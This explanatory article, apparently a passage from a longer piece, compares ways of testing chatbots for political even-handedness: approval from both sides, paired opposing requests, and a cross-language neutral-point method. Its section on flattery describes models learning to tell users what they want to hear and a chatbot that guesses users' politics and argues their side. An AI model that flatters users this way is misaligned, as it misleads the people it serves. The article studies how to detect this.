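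Even so, people didn't treat fairness and approval as quite the same thing. When a balanced answer replaced a one-sided one, approval fell several times more than perceived fairness. So some people apparently liked the balanced answer less but didn't consider it less fair.

The written comments also suggest that people notice balance. Among participants who liked a balanced answer, 66% mentioned its even-handed presentation, compared with 14% of those who liked a one-sided answer. Few people disliked the balanced answers, but 45% of those who did complained that the answers were one-sided or left something out. Stray and colleagues mention a well-known finding that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. One participant had the opposite complaint, writing "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

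The fact that most users find a company's chatbot fair is weak evidence that it is even-handed. The company would learn more by showing each person a pair of answers to opposed requests and asking whether the chatbot had helped one side more.

### Does approval reward flattery?

If approval is the standard, an answer may pass because it tells people what they want to hear. Gaebler and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often prefer answers that match their views, and that models trained on those preferences can learn to flatter users at the expense of the truth.

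Maximum equal approval avoids the simplest version of this, because the same answer has to satisfy people who disagree. If a chatbot calls all abortions murder to please opponents of abortion, it loses the approval of supporters of abortion rights. Stray and colleagues add that people will object if an answer makes a weak case for their own side or a misleading one for the other. They therefore expect disagreement between the two sides to make answers more accurate, and note that a similar process has worked for fact-checking by the public. They also found that people who approved of an answer were more likely to trust the model and to want to use it again, and they think the purpose of neutrality is to earn that trust and continued use.

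They accept that approval isn't the same as truth, and that their prediction about accuracy needs testing. It seems most likely to hold when one side knows a claim is false and objects to it, and less likely when both sides share a mistake or the truth annoys everyone. Both camps might approve of an answer that praised their sincerity and avoided every difficult fact about abortion.

The study's figures also show why a company might be tempted to flatter users by having its chatbot guess their politics and argue their side. Conservatives would give that chatbot 0.74 and liberals 0.75, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for the balanced answer. A company that cared only about approval would choose the flattering chatbot, and the two sides would approve of it almost equally.

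Gaebler and colleagues took a question in which the user stated an opinion, removed the opinion, and asked again. If the substance of the answer changed, the model had probably been agreeing with the user for the sake of it. When the researchers penalised this behaviour in training, the models became much less sensitive to users' stated beliefs. A developer could run the same check by asking a model "I'm a Catholic and I'm against abortion. Is abortion wrong?", then asking only "Is abortion wrong?" and comparing the answers.

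### A model compared with itself

Both methods need someone outside the model to judge its answers. Amayuelas and colleagues wanted a measure that depends less on anyone's idea of the political centre. They asked each model to write passages for a position, passages against it, and neutral passages on the same topic, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two groups.

The method has four steps:

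1. For one model, one language and one topic, the model writes ten passages of each kind, all from different prompts.
2. Other software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell that model's "for" passages from its "against" passages.
4. The classifier gives each neutral passage a score between −1 and +1, depending on which group it resembles more. The average, after some adjustment to combine three versions of the software, is the model's neutral point.

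Suppose a model writes arguments for and against immigration, along with neutral passages, in both English and Spanish. In English, the neutral passages fall halfway between the two sets of arguments, but in Spanish they fall three-quarters of the way towards the arguments in favour. (These positions are invented.) The model is inconsistent because its neutral passages moved relative to its own arguments, and we can see this without deciding where the true centre is.

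The researchers did this for 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, which produced about 74,000 passages. Language accounted for 62% of the consistent differences in the neutral point, topic for 26% and model for 12%. The pattern was similar enough across models that the average of ten predicted the eleventh reasonably well.

The largest gap was on democracy, but two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together on another, or switch which was more conservative. So one language isn't conservative and another liberal across all topics, and a developer can't fix the problem by adding the same correction to everything the model writes in Greek.

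The wording of a prompt mattered even more than its language. Differences among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, made up 88% of all the variation. Consistent differences made up the other 12%, with language explaining about 7.5% of the total and the choice of model about 1.5%. If someone asks a chatbot one question once and posts the answer as proof of its politics, the answer may mostly reflect how they phrased the question.

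The language result also depends on a single translation. The researchers had a model translate short phrases from English and built all the prompts from them. A slightly loaded translation would have affected all 11 models in the same way, which might explain part of the shared pattern. They say they would need a second, independent translation to separate the effect of the language from that of the wording. Human readers agreed only moderately with the classifier about individual passages, but agreed more closely about averages for whole topics.

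A summary can fall midway between two sides and still be unfair. If a model caricatures both the case against abortion and the case for it, a summary halfway between the caricatures will misrepresent both sides.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested models with paired requests, using the passages they already had. Their main grader judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. The problem was worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs were even, and the imbalance favoured the same side in all 11 models. Someone unhappy with how one chatbot handles these topics would probably not do much better with another.

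### Passing one test and failing another

Claude and Grok models have done well on paired requests but less well when conservatives and liberals judged their default answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% on Anthropic's paired requests. Conservatives gave the default answers of Claude Opus 4.6, from the same family, 0.64, and liberals gave them 0.70. Grok 4 scored 96% on paired requests, but both sides preferred the balanced answer to the default answers of Grok 4.1.

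The versions differ, so these are not exact comparisons, but the results don't contradict each other. A model may argue either side well when someone asks for it and still favour one side when nobody does. Some imaginary chatbots show how far the tests can come apart:

| What the chatbot does | Paired requests | Approval from both sides | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes equally good essays for each side but slants its summaries | Passes | Fails | Off-centre |
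| Writes equally poor essays for each side and a dull summary | May pass | Equal but low | Central |
| Gives everyone the same balanced answer, even people who asked for one side | Depends on the grader | Passes | Impossible to measure |
| Gives every user an answer that supports their apparent opinion | Passes | Fails, if both sides read each answer | May be central |

The chatbot in the third row has no neutral point because it never writes a case for or against anything. If GPT-5 graded its replies to paired requests, it might pass the chatbot, since both users get the same polite reply. Claude would probably fail the chatbot for not writing the essays.

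The tests give different results because they measure different things. Paired requests measure how a chatbot treats one user compared with another. Comparing answers across languages does too when the users are in the same situation, as when an English speaker and a Spanish speaker live in the same American town, under the same abortion law, but get different accounts of the dispute. The approval and neutral-point tests measure how the chatbot presents the dispute. None of the tests shows whether the company had good reasons for its rules or chose them by a fair procedure.

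A developer should therefore choose the test to suit the request. Paired requests suit a request for the strongest case against abortion. Approval from both sides suits "Is abortion wrong?", because one answer has to serve people who disagree. It also suits the angry message about murdering babies, but the test has to include messages like it, because Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of answers to charged questions than to neutral ones. For "What is the legal limit here?", the developer needs to check the answer against the law. An even-handed chatbot could still give everyone the same wrong number of weeks, and a woman who relied on it might miss the deadline.
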